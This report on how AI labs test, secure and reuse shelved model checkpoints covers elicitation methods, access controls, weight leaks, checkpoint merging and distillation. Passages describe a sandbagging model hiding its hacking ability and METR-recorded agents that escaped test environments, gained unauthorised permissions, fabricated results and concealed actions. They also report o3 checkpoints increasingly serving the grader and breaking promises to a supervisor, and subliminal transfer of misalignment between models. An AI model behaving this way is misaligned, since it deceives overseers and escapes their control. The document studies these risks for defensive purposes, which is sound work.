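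The first stage mattered because ordinary reinforcement learning needs an occasional success. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that the weights don't change if every attempt earns zero. A failed reinforcement-learning run is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that had about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a particular film quotation. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent.

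### Telling a missed ability from a new one

When an old checkpoint suddenly does well, the ability may have been present but missed, nearly present and easy to add, or created by the new training. Olmo-3-7B's mathematical ability is the clearest example of the first case, because two uninformative tokens brought it out without any change to the weights.

An ability is nearly present when the model has the component skills but can't yet combine them reliably. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how small errors compound over a chain of reasoning. If a model gets each of ten steps right 60 per cent of the time, it completes the chain 0.6 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 90 per cent raises that to 35 per cent, which can look like a new ability. But having the component skills is not always enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems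 learned to handle longer ones through reinforcement learning, while a model that knew only the individual steps did not improve. An earlier study found that models could learn to combine skills without such examples, so the question remains unsettled.

How quickly a model learns is a useful clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much general information a model absorbs during training. For each new example, they record the model's prediction error before it learns from that example, then subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples. The sum is the excess description length:

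EDL = Σ (error before learning example i − final error on new examples)

Suppose the error falls from 2.0 to 0.2 over a training set of 1,000 examples. The EDL is about 9 if nearly all of the fall comes in the first five examples, and about 900 if the error falls steadily across the whole set. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. However, Donoway and colleagues point out that a model also learns the format of the answers early on, which can look like a quick gain in ability.

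Comparing checkpoints helps to show whether new training taught a skill or drew on what the model had already learned. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the same post-training to Olmo 3 7B checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and found that the gains depended on how far pretraining had progressed. A lab could likewise give identical training to a shelved model and an early checkpoint from the same run. If both improve equally, the new training probably taught the skill, but if only the shelved model improves, it had already learned something that the new training relied on.

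| Experiment | What a positive result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or opening words | The ability was present | The prompt may contain the solution |
| Make hundreds of checked attempts | The ability was present but unreliable | Lucky guesses, or a faulty checker |
| Train on one demonstration | The ability was present or close | The demonstration may teach the task |
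| Give an early checkpoint the same training | Unequal gains point to existing knowledge | The early checkpoint may be too weak to learn anything |
| Use partial rewards after hundreds of failures | The training probably added the ability | The model may have had a very low success rate |

One result from the UK contest shows why a single test isn't enough. Training a sandbagging model on one demonstration raised its hacking score by about 35 points, but the password had raised it by only 13. The training apparently restored the ability the model was hiding and then improved it.

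For storage security, whether a checkpoint has an ability or only nearly has it matters less than how much work it takes to get the ability working. A thief with the weights could manage either a better prompt or a day of fine-tuning. If the ability needs a long and expensive training run, the stolen checkpoint saves the thief much less.

### What to test before shelving

A lab can start with the methods that take the fewest resources, searching for a good prompt or opening and then making at least 200 attempts at each dangerous task that a program can check. It can then run the checkpoint in the lab's best current harness and fine-tune a copy on one to sixteen good demonstrations of each dangerous task. It should do all this before it breaks up the team that trained the model, because those people know the model's prompts and tools best.

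A lab can also use a model's success over repeated attempts to decide whether to pay for reinforcement learning. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that how often a small Llama model succeeded within 12 tries strongly predicted how much it would gain from reinforcement learning on different medical calculations (R² = 0.91). A model with a low result could still learn. On dosage questions, training on about 2,000 worked examples followed by reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 70 points.

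The lab should also test the base checkpoint, even if its scores have stopped rising. *No Second Run* (2026) recommends measuring at each stage of pretraining how much post-training can improve the model, because this potential can keep growing while the base model's scores level off.

AI agents could do much of the work. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trained small base models without human help and raised their score on calling software functions from 1.5 to 75.9 per cent. The agents did far worse on other tests, and nearly all of the models they trained scored below chance on GPQA. Agents have improved since that study, but an agent's failure to improve a checkpoint still doesn't prove that a specialist would fail.

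The results belong in the failure record along with the prompts, the number of attempts, the harness and the fine-tuning data. Without those details, a later team can't tell which methods are new.

### Leaving a margin and deciding when to retest

Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which a developer applies protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability the developer considers dangerous. For a shelved checkpoint, the buffer has to cover any improvements in elicitation that appear before the next test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were equivalent to about a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, the gain would be ninefold after two years and 27-fold after three.

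A lab that plans to retest in a year could therefore protect a checkpoint as if it had three to five times the training compute behind it. The lower figure is Anthropic's annual estimate, and most of the techniques in the 2023 review produced gains larger than the upper one. Labs already estimate how scores rise with compute, so they can estimate such a model's likely score on a dangerous task. The margin should be wider in mathematics and other areas where single techniques have produced much larger gains. These are rough figures for setting a default. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* accepts that uncertainty about elicitation is also a good reason to restrict access to a model.

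Whatever its safety framework requires, a lab has good reason to retest a checkpoint when:

- a new method improves a current model by more than the margin allows for
- researchers find a way to train models on a kind of task at which the checkpoint never succeeded
- someone wants to train the checkpoint further or give more people access to it
- a model from the same branch shows an unexpected ability, or turns out to have been sandbagging
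- the period that the margin was meant to cover runs out.

The lab can try each new method on a few checkpoints first, starting with the largest and those that came closest to a dangerous level, and retest others only if the scores rise. No lab appears to have published a retest of a shelved frontier checkpoint, so the evidence for this approach comes from open and commercial models.

### When an open model is already stronger

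This effort may be wasted if anyone can download a better model. The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A criminal gains very little by stealing a shelved checkpoint once an open model has all of its dangerous capabilities.

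For many old checkpoints, this is a good reason to stop testing for misuse. But the lab first has to test the checkpoint and the open model on the same dangerous tasks with the same elicitation. Comparing the checkpoint's old score with the open model's latest one would repeat the original mistake. A higher average for the open model on general benchmarks isn't enough either, because the shelved model may have had unusual training in biology or hacking.

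The objection is much weaker for recent failures, because a lab may abandon a model that is stronger than anything available to the public, and open models could take some time to catch up. Stronger open models also don't change the risk of a checkpoint misbehaving inside the lab. If a model schemed or cheated in testing, staff need to know what it can do before they load it again.

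## Who can load an old checkpoint, and how some have leaked

A lab that retests a shelved checkpoint has to let somebody load it, but many people with no current reason to load it may also be able to. Anyone who can read the weights can copy the model, train it further and run it on another company's machines, and the lab can't recall the copy. If people can only query the model, they send prompts to a server and get answers back while the weights stay on the server, and the lab can cut off their access in minutes.

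### How research access works

During a training run, checkpoints are saved to shared storage, where many people and programs need to read them. Engineers use them to resume the run after a crash, evaluators to test the model as it develops, and post-training teams to start new branches. Setting permissions file by file would be slow when a run saves thousands of checkpoints, so administrators usually grant access to a whole storage area. They do this through a role, a named set of permissions that they can give to a person or a team. Every checkpoint saved in that area then has the same permissions.

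Researchers who only want to try a model normally use an internal serving endpoint, an address on the company's network that accepts prompts and returns answers. They identify themselves with an account or an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Automated tests use keys too. A key works until it expires or somebody cancels it, and many have no expiry date.

When a project ends, its checkpoints stay in the same storage area with the same permissions unless someone changes them. People who move to other teams may keep their access because nobody has a reason to remove it, and new staff may be given access because they need other data in that area. An old checkpoint could therefore be accessible to more people than it was during the project. This is an inference from how shared storage usually works, and no frontier lab appears to have published how many people can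 access its old models.

A thief needs only one account that can read a checkpoint, so the risk rises with the number of accounts. If each account has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 26 per cent with 300 accounts (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) and about 1 per cent with ten.

### What is known about staff access

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

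Saunders described flaws in OpenAI's controls. He did not say that the company had given hundreds of people permission to read GPT-4's weights, or that anyone had taken them. He had resigned because he lost faith in the company's judgement, and his testimony doesn't include dates or technical details that an outsider could check. Still, he had worked inside the company, and if he was right, many more people could get hold of a model than were authorised to.

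Three months before the hearing, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described fairly strict controls. Staff request permissions through an internal service called AccessManager. More than one person must approve access to storage that contains model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless renewed. The research network also blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, which makes it harder for someone who can read a file to send it elsewhere.

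Both accounts could be accurate, since Saunders described the past and OpenAI described its current system. Broad access also seems hard to avoid, judging by the company's description. OpenAI added GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest narrower roles, because staff would otherwise depend on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". It also allows exceptions when research requires them, and compensates with other safeguards.

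OpenAI called unreleased weights "paramount to protect", but it did not set out separate rules for abandoned checkpoints. Without such rules, if a permission covers a storage area instead of a single model, a researcher who renews it for current work could also keep access to every old checkpoint stored there.

Later statements are less specific. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it had invested significantly in safeguards against insider threats, including for unreleased weights. In a security document for its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company promises continuous oversight of all personnel with access to its models. Neither statement includes the number of people with access to the models or the number who can read weights.

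For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR their strongest internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR recorded 44 incidents in which agents knowingly went against what their users wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments or gained permissions they were not meant to have, and some fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

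METR studied agents that companies use internally, so its findings are weak evidence of how often anyone loads a shelved model. But they do mean that a lab has to consider software as well as staff when it sets permissions. An agent that runs experiments for a researcher may be able to open whatever the researcher can, including old checkpoints. If it also tries to gain further permissions, a rule that people must ask before loading a model won't stop it.

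Almost no public sources describe the informal reuse of failed checkpoints. Staff might open an abandoned model out of curiosity, use it as a baseline for an experiment, or build on it without telling the team that rejected it. Saunders's testimony and METR's findings make it plausible that some people or agents could do this, but neither shows that they do.

Some reuse of old checkpoints is plausible because storage is cheap, people tend to keep their access after a project ends, and a model that failed in an interesting way is useful for comparison. But an old checkpoint may need old code to run, and most researchers would rather work with a newer and better model. Reuse could be routine at one lab and almost unknown at another. Some internal models have few users even when they are available, as IM1 did before OpenAI restricted access to it.

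### Resetting access when a model is shelved

Permissions are easiest to fix when a lab shelves the model. The lab can remove existing permissions, shut down the endpoints, and make anyone who wants to load the checkpoint request access again. Four controls would then cover most ordinary risks.

| Control | How it works | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One current employee is responsible for the checkpoint, with a successor if that person leaves | Some administration, and delays when the owner is away |
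| Expiry date | Each permission or key lapses after a fixed period, such as 30 days | Renewals, and the risk that a long experiment stops partway |
| Approval by two people | Nobody can grant access alone | A wait of hours or days, which may discourage quick checks |
| Log of every load | Software records who loaded which file, on which machine and for what purpose | Little extra work, but less privacy |

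Assigning an owner comes first because someone has to run the other controls. Without an owner, a request for access may go to a manager who has never heard of the model, and a security warning may go to someone who has left the company. One person can own a whole branch of checkpoints, so a lab with several thousand files doesn't need a separate owner for each.

An expiry date ends a person's permission to load a checkpoint but leaves the checkpoint in storage. This is useful because nobody has to remember to revoke access. If the researchers move on and nobody renews their access, eventually no one can load the checkpoint.

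Requiring approval by two people takes the most time. If a lab receives 200 requests a month and each approver spends ten minutes on each one, the two approvers together spend about 67 hours a month, a little under half of one full-time job. The researchers' waiting time probably matters more, especially for someone who only wants to spend an afternoon testing a new prompt on an old model. A lab can reduce the delay by approving a project for two weeks instead of approving each load separately, while still logging every load.

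Suspicious loads should be easier to spot in the logs for shelved models than for current ones, which people and programs load all the time. If nobody has used a checkpoint for six months, the software can alert its owner the next time it is loaded. The log needs to identify the person behind an automated job, since "evaluation service" could mean anyone. It should also include the file's hash.

Logs don't prevent theft, so a lab also needs to restrict what people can do with the weights. Most of the cheaper tests in the previous section, such as searching for prompts and making repeated attempts, only require queries, so the lab can put the checkpoint on a temporary endpoint for them. Fine-tuning requires more access, but a researcher could submit training data to a managed service without ever getting the weights. Research on a model's internal activity would be harder to do this way.

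OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU that will run them. This would protect old checkpoints even if their storage permissions were out of date.

Introducing these controls in a hurry can disrupt research. After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. The company wrote that meeting its higher security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

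That burden came from restricting models that researchers were using every day. Restricting a shelved checkpoint should be much less of a burden, because few people are waiting for it. The main danger is that access becomes so slow that nobody retests the model or uses it to investigate an incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident, so the approval process should also let outsiders request access.

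### A customer's employee leaks an old Mistral model

In late January 2024, a language model called Miqu-1-70B appeared on the forum 4chan. Days later, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was one of Mistral's. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly".

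Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored with fewer digits to make the file smaller. It was also watermarked, which can help a company trace a copy to the customer that received it.

Mistral had moved on from this model, but there is no sign that the company considered it a failure. The Decoder reported that in the first tests by outside users, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most measures. It sometimes beat Mistral Medium, one of the company's commercial models, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. These were informal tests of a compressed copy, so they don't give a precise ranking, but they do show that a model a company calls old can still compete with the models it offers the public.

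Anyone could download the file, and those who did can use their copies indefinitely, since a watermark can't delete them. Mistral lost control of the weights themselves, which did not happen in any of the later cases described here.

### One xAI key opens 60 models

An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published an API key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The models included an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and one labelled as a research version. Some seemed to have received extra training on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

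Two of the model names end in what look like dates, 18 October and 4 November 2024. If xAI made the models on those dates, both were about four months old when the first warning went out. xAI may still have been using them, but their age suggests that the key covered models that had accumulated from different projects, and that nobody had limited it to the ones its owner needed.

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed passwords and keys, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. A few hours later the code disappeared from GitHub. Neither xAI nor the employee answered questions from KrebsOnSecurity.

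Anyone who found the key could have used it to query the models, but not to copy their weights. The report doesn't identify a malicious user. Taking down the code would not have ended the exposure, because anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it until xAI cancelled it.

In July 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, had published another xAI key over a weekend. Even after the spring leak, a single key could still open more than four dozen of the company's models, and this time the key belonged to someone outside the company.

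### An early GPT-4 reaches users in India

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's strange behaviour months earlier. It later emerged that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing in India before OpenAI released the model.

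Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure for approving such tests. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before they were first released or used in another product. Microsoft also wrote that this review covered GPT-4.

The test in India went ahead without the board's approval and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's claim to have reviewed GPT-4 could still be true if the review came after the test started.

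It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against the test, but also that its leadership was uninformed at the time. The advice may have come from staff who did not tell their superiors, though this is a guess.

In early 2023, Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". A spokesman later denied to The New York Times that the tests had involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed GPT-4's involvement after the New Yorker published its investigation. It remains unclear how long Indian users had access to GPT-4. The 2020 date doesn't show when that access began, because Microsoft was referring to the chat feature and its older models.

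Microsoft had legitimate access to the model, so this was not a leak in the usual sense. But users should not have had access yet, and they were testing an unapproved model without knowing what it was.

### Outsiders use Anthropic's Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but restricted it to selected partners because it was good enough at hacking to enable dangerous attacks. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They got in through a forum member's account at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

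The group had been using Mythos regularly when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Fortune (2026) dates the start to earlier that month, so the access had lasted less than three weeks. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter, but it also saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim of access is fairly strong.

The same person said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. This is the part of the story most relevant to shelved checkpoints, but also the least certain, because nobody has publicly identified those models. They might have been old experiments, future products, or versions the contractor was testing that week.

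Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

The group used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder. This may have made the activity harder to notice, because monitoring for cyberattacks would have been unlikely to flag someone building a web page.

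### Which controls would have helped

Each case began with someone who had legitimate access. The Mistral customer and the Mythos contractor had permission to use a model, the xAI employee had a working key, and Microsoft was OpenAI's partner. There is no public evidence that anyone broke into a lab's weight storage. Most of the people involved worked outside the company that trained the model, so it had less control over what they did.

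These four cases may not be typical. They became public because users, journalists or security researchers noticed something, and people outside a lab are unlikely to notice an employee loading an abandoned checkpoint. Public cases will therefore tend to involve customers and contractors, even if misuse by staff is more common.

None of the four cases clearly involves a failed checkpoint, either. Mistral's model was superseded, GPT-4 and Mythos were new, and xAI's key covered a mix of models. The cases are still comparable to shelved models because permissions work the same way whether or not a model succeeded.

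| Case | Control most likely to have helped | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Letting customers query the model without receiving the weights | Some customers need to run models on their own machines |
| xAI | Keys that expire and cover only a few models | Someone could still use the key before it expired |
| Microsoft | Approval that software enforces before a model can go live | OpenAI can't enforce it on a partner's systems alone |
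| Mythos | Logs that flag unfamiliar users, and narrower access for contractors | A careful intruder may look like the real account holder |

An expiry date would have made the clearest difference at xAI. If every key had expired after 30 days, the one GitGuardian found on 2 March would have stopped working by 1 April at the latest, even if the employee never read the warning. A named owner would also have helped, if the warning had reached that person. Limiting each key to a few models would have reduced the damage from the first day.

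An expiry date on the contractor's access would probably not have kept the group out of Mythos, because the access was current and the group started using it immediately. Checking the logs would have had a better chance of catching them, since an evaluator building websites from an unfamiliar device is unusual even if each request is innocent. Restricting the contractor's account to the models it was evaluating that week could have kept the group away from other unreleased models, though not from Mythos.

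Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board was already a stronger version of two-person approval. If the reports are right, Microsoft could launch the test without the board's approval, so the requirement depended on people following it. A lab that shelves a model should build the requirement into the storage system, so that it releases the weights only after both approvals are on record, however senior the person asking.

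Naming an owner for a checkpoint, setting an expiry date and logging every load on the lab's machines work only while the lab holds the weights. Mistral could have done all three for its old model, and the customer's employee could still have posted the file. Before sending a checkpoint to anyone outside, a lab has to assume that the copy may survive long after the lab has shelved the original.

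## Reusing failed runs in later models and in research

A lab can still recover some of what it spent on computing for a model it has shelved. Engineers can train the weights further, average them with other checkpoints, or train a new model on the shelved model's answers. Researchers can study the model to learn when a fault developed. Reuse can also pass the fault on to another model. In some experiments, this happened even after researchers had removed every visible trace of the fault from the training data.

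### From Orion to GPT-4.5

The most direct kind of reuse is continued training. A lab loads the weights of a disappointing model and either pretrains it on more data or post-trains it to see how good an assistant it becomes.

The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, known inside the company as Orion, which two former employees told Fortune (2025) was originally supposed to be GPT-5. In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion had improved on GPT-4 by less than expected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-4.5 release within weeks, sets stage for GPT-5*. *OpenAI plans to release new GPT-4.5 model in coming weeks, says Altman* (Metz) also describes "stumbling blocks" in its development that year. In February 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5 (post reproduced in Willison, 2025).

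The launch of GPT-4.5 was muted. Fortune reported that Altman praised the model's advice but also tried to lower expectations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that testers preferred the model to GPT-4o on 57 to 63 per cent of queries, depending on the type of query, so a model that fell short as GPT-5 could still be released as a smaller upgrade.

Altman's post links GPT-4.5 to a project that may have included several training runs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model uses the weights that disappointed OpenAI in 2024 or weights from a later run.

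### Merging checkpoints

Merging combines several checkpoints by averaging their weights, with no further training. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of checkpoint i, and wᵢ for its share of the mixture, the merged model is:

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ, where Σ wᵢ = 1

Merging two checkpoints in equal shares averages their weights, so a weight that is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The checkpoints must have the same architecture, and merging usually works best when they are closely related. The merged model is the same size as each of the original checkpoints and takes the same amount of compute to run.

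*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study, explains why averaging checkpoints can help. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 and the loss is the square of the weight. Two checkpoints with values of 2 and −1 have losses of 4 and 1, but their average, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. If the values are 2 and 1, the average is 1.5 and its loss is 2.25, which is worse than the better checkpoint's loss of 1. Merging therefore helps most when the checkpoints miss the best value in different directions. The argument applies only to checkpoints near the same low point in the loss.

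Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, tried merging models that a lab would normally discard. They took 16 checkpoints, each with 104 billion parameters, from separate training runs at Cohere, a Canadian AI company. The eight from supervised fine-tuning tended to be better at coding, and the eight from preference optimization tended to be better at following instructions.

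A search algorithm proposed 50 sets of shares, one after another, and the researchers built and tested a merged model for each. The table gives the average score on each pair of tests.

| Abilities tested | Best single checkpoint | Equal average of all 16 | Best merge from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and following instructions | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Coding and multistep reasoning | 40.5 | 42.7 | 44.4 |
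| General knowledge and following instructions | 50.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |

The best merges used almost all the checkpoints, including some very poor ones. One checkpoint scored zero on the reasoning test because it answered every question with code. It still made up 9 per cent of the best merge for coding and reasoning, compared with 6.25 per cent in an equal split. A lab that kept only its highest-scoring checkpoints would have discarded this useful one.

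The search took about 10 per cent of the compute needed for one model's fine-tuning and preference optimization. However, it chose the shares using the same benchmarks on which it reported its gains, so part of the improvement may come from fitting those benchmarks. Results on other tests were mixed. On a separate coding test, the merge in the table's first row scored 32.3, compared with 28.0 for the checkpoint that was best at following instructions. But on a conversation test, the merge scored 8.07 out of 10, compared with 8.50 for that checkpoint.

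Li and colleagues instead merged checkpoints from a single pretraining run, usually ten at a time. Merging raised scores on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 31.1 to 36.6 for a 13-billion-parameter model and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a 100-billion-parameter model. Labs normally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle. Merging gave a similar benefit much earlier, so a lab could use it to preview a run's final score before deciding whether to abandon the run. The later paper *Extra-Merge* (2026) treats giving each checkpoint an equal share as the standard method because it gave the lowest and most stable loss.

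Merging may also rescue a broken run. Li and colleagues deliberately trained a small model at an extremely high learning rate until its loss shot up and did not recover. They averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse, resumed training from the average, and got past the point where the original run had failed. They did not test resuming from just one of the three checkpoints, so averaging may not have been necessary.

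Neither study measured whether merging passes on bad behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues' search optimised only for benchmark scores. If one of the 16 checkpoints had learned to cheat, the search could have given it a large share of the merged model without anyone noticing.

### Training on a failed model's outputs

A lab can also reuse a model's output. The old model answers a set of prompts, people or programs discard the bad answers, and a new model trains on the rest. The new model doesn't use the old one's weights, so the two can differ in size and design.

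The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025 together with its better-known model R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving it worked examples to imitate. The model's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model it had used for R1-Zero. It fine-tuned this model on thousands of readable solutions, some of which were R1-Zero outputs that people had cleaned up, and then began reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek therefore used R1-Zero's text to train R1, but not its weights. The solutions also came from other sources, so it's hard to tell how much R1-Zero contributed.

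Distillation can also use the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which don't appear in the finished text. A student model trained to match them learns which other tokens were plausible at each point and how probable each one was.

Meta used an unreleased model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as a teacher in this way. Behemoth had 288 billion parameters active at a time, according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025). *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes its role in training Scout and Maverick, the two smaller models that Meta released in April 2025. Behemoth was still in training then, according to a post by Meta's head of generative AI that Willison quotes.

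Meta had planned to present Behemoth in April but postponed it, first to June and then to the autumn. Staff worried that its performance wouldn't match what Meta had said in public, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Analytics India Magazine. The magazine also reports that the teams working on Behemoth stopped testing it after Meta announced its superintelligence lab in mid-2025. Meta does not appear to have released the model since or said what happened to the weights.

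A similar story about Anthropic is disputed. The company announced Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but never released it, as The Decoder notes. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished the model and used it to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay the following month that no larger or more expensive model was used in any part of 3.5 Sonnet's training.

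Amodei was in a position to know, although he was also arguing about how cheaply companies could train good models. His denial may cover only the first of the two versions of 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June and October 2024, because he dated the training to nine to twelve months before his essay, and that fits the first version better. Outsiders can't check either account, so the claim about 3.5 Opus remains unproven. Meta's use of Behemoth is much better evidence that labs use unreleased models to train their products.

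### Studying old checkpoints

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its grader rewarded instead of what its users or developers wanted.

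These two motives are hard to tell apart, because a grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader preferred, the checkpoint was following the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

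The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is how often one copy uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style, and p₂ is how often the other copy uses the same style when it believes the other party prefers it. A positive Δ means the checkpoint favours the grader.

The researchers tested three coding choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 coding tests. On average across all the tests, the preference for the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority.

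Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested such a model for honesty might get an excellent result only because the model had guessed what the test was for.

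Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority but did poorly with a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The trend in o3 was also weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Because the run had no safety training, the results don't show how the released version of o3 would behave.

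OpenAI had already used the earliest and latest checkpoints in a study of training against scheming, so they contributed to at least two of its research projects. The new study also left behind 144 altered copies from the coding-style tests alone, all trained to hold false beliefs. These copies need a label like the one on Shapiro's disposable runs.

### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

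A lab that trains on a misbehaving model's outputs would naturally remove the bad examples first. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this may not be enough, because a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

In one experiment, the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a student model, GPT-4.1 nano, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent after it. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way.

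The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, a GPT-4.1 teacher produced numbers for a student from Alibaba's Qwen family.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change in its weights, Δ_T. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each weight affects that output. A student that starts from the same base and takes one small step towards the teacher's output changes its own weights by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the size of the step. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives:

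Δ_S · Δ_T = η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and it usually points partly towards that change. Training on a list of numbers can therefore move the student towards everything that makes the teacher different, including a preference for owls. If the student has a different base model, its J is also different and the guarantee no longer holds.

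*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes, from a model's internal activity, that the signal depends partly on components specific to one model, so it transfers less well to others. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also finds much weaker transfer between different models.

### Later tests of the effect

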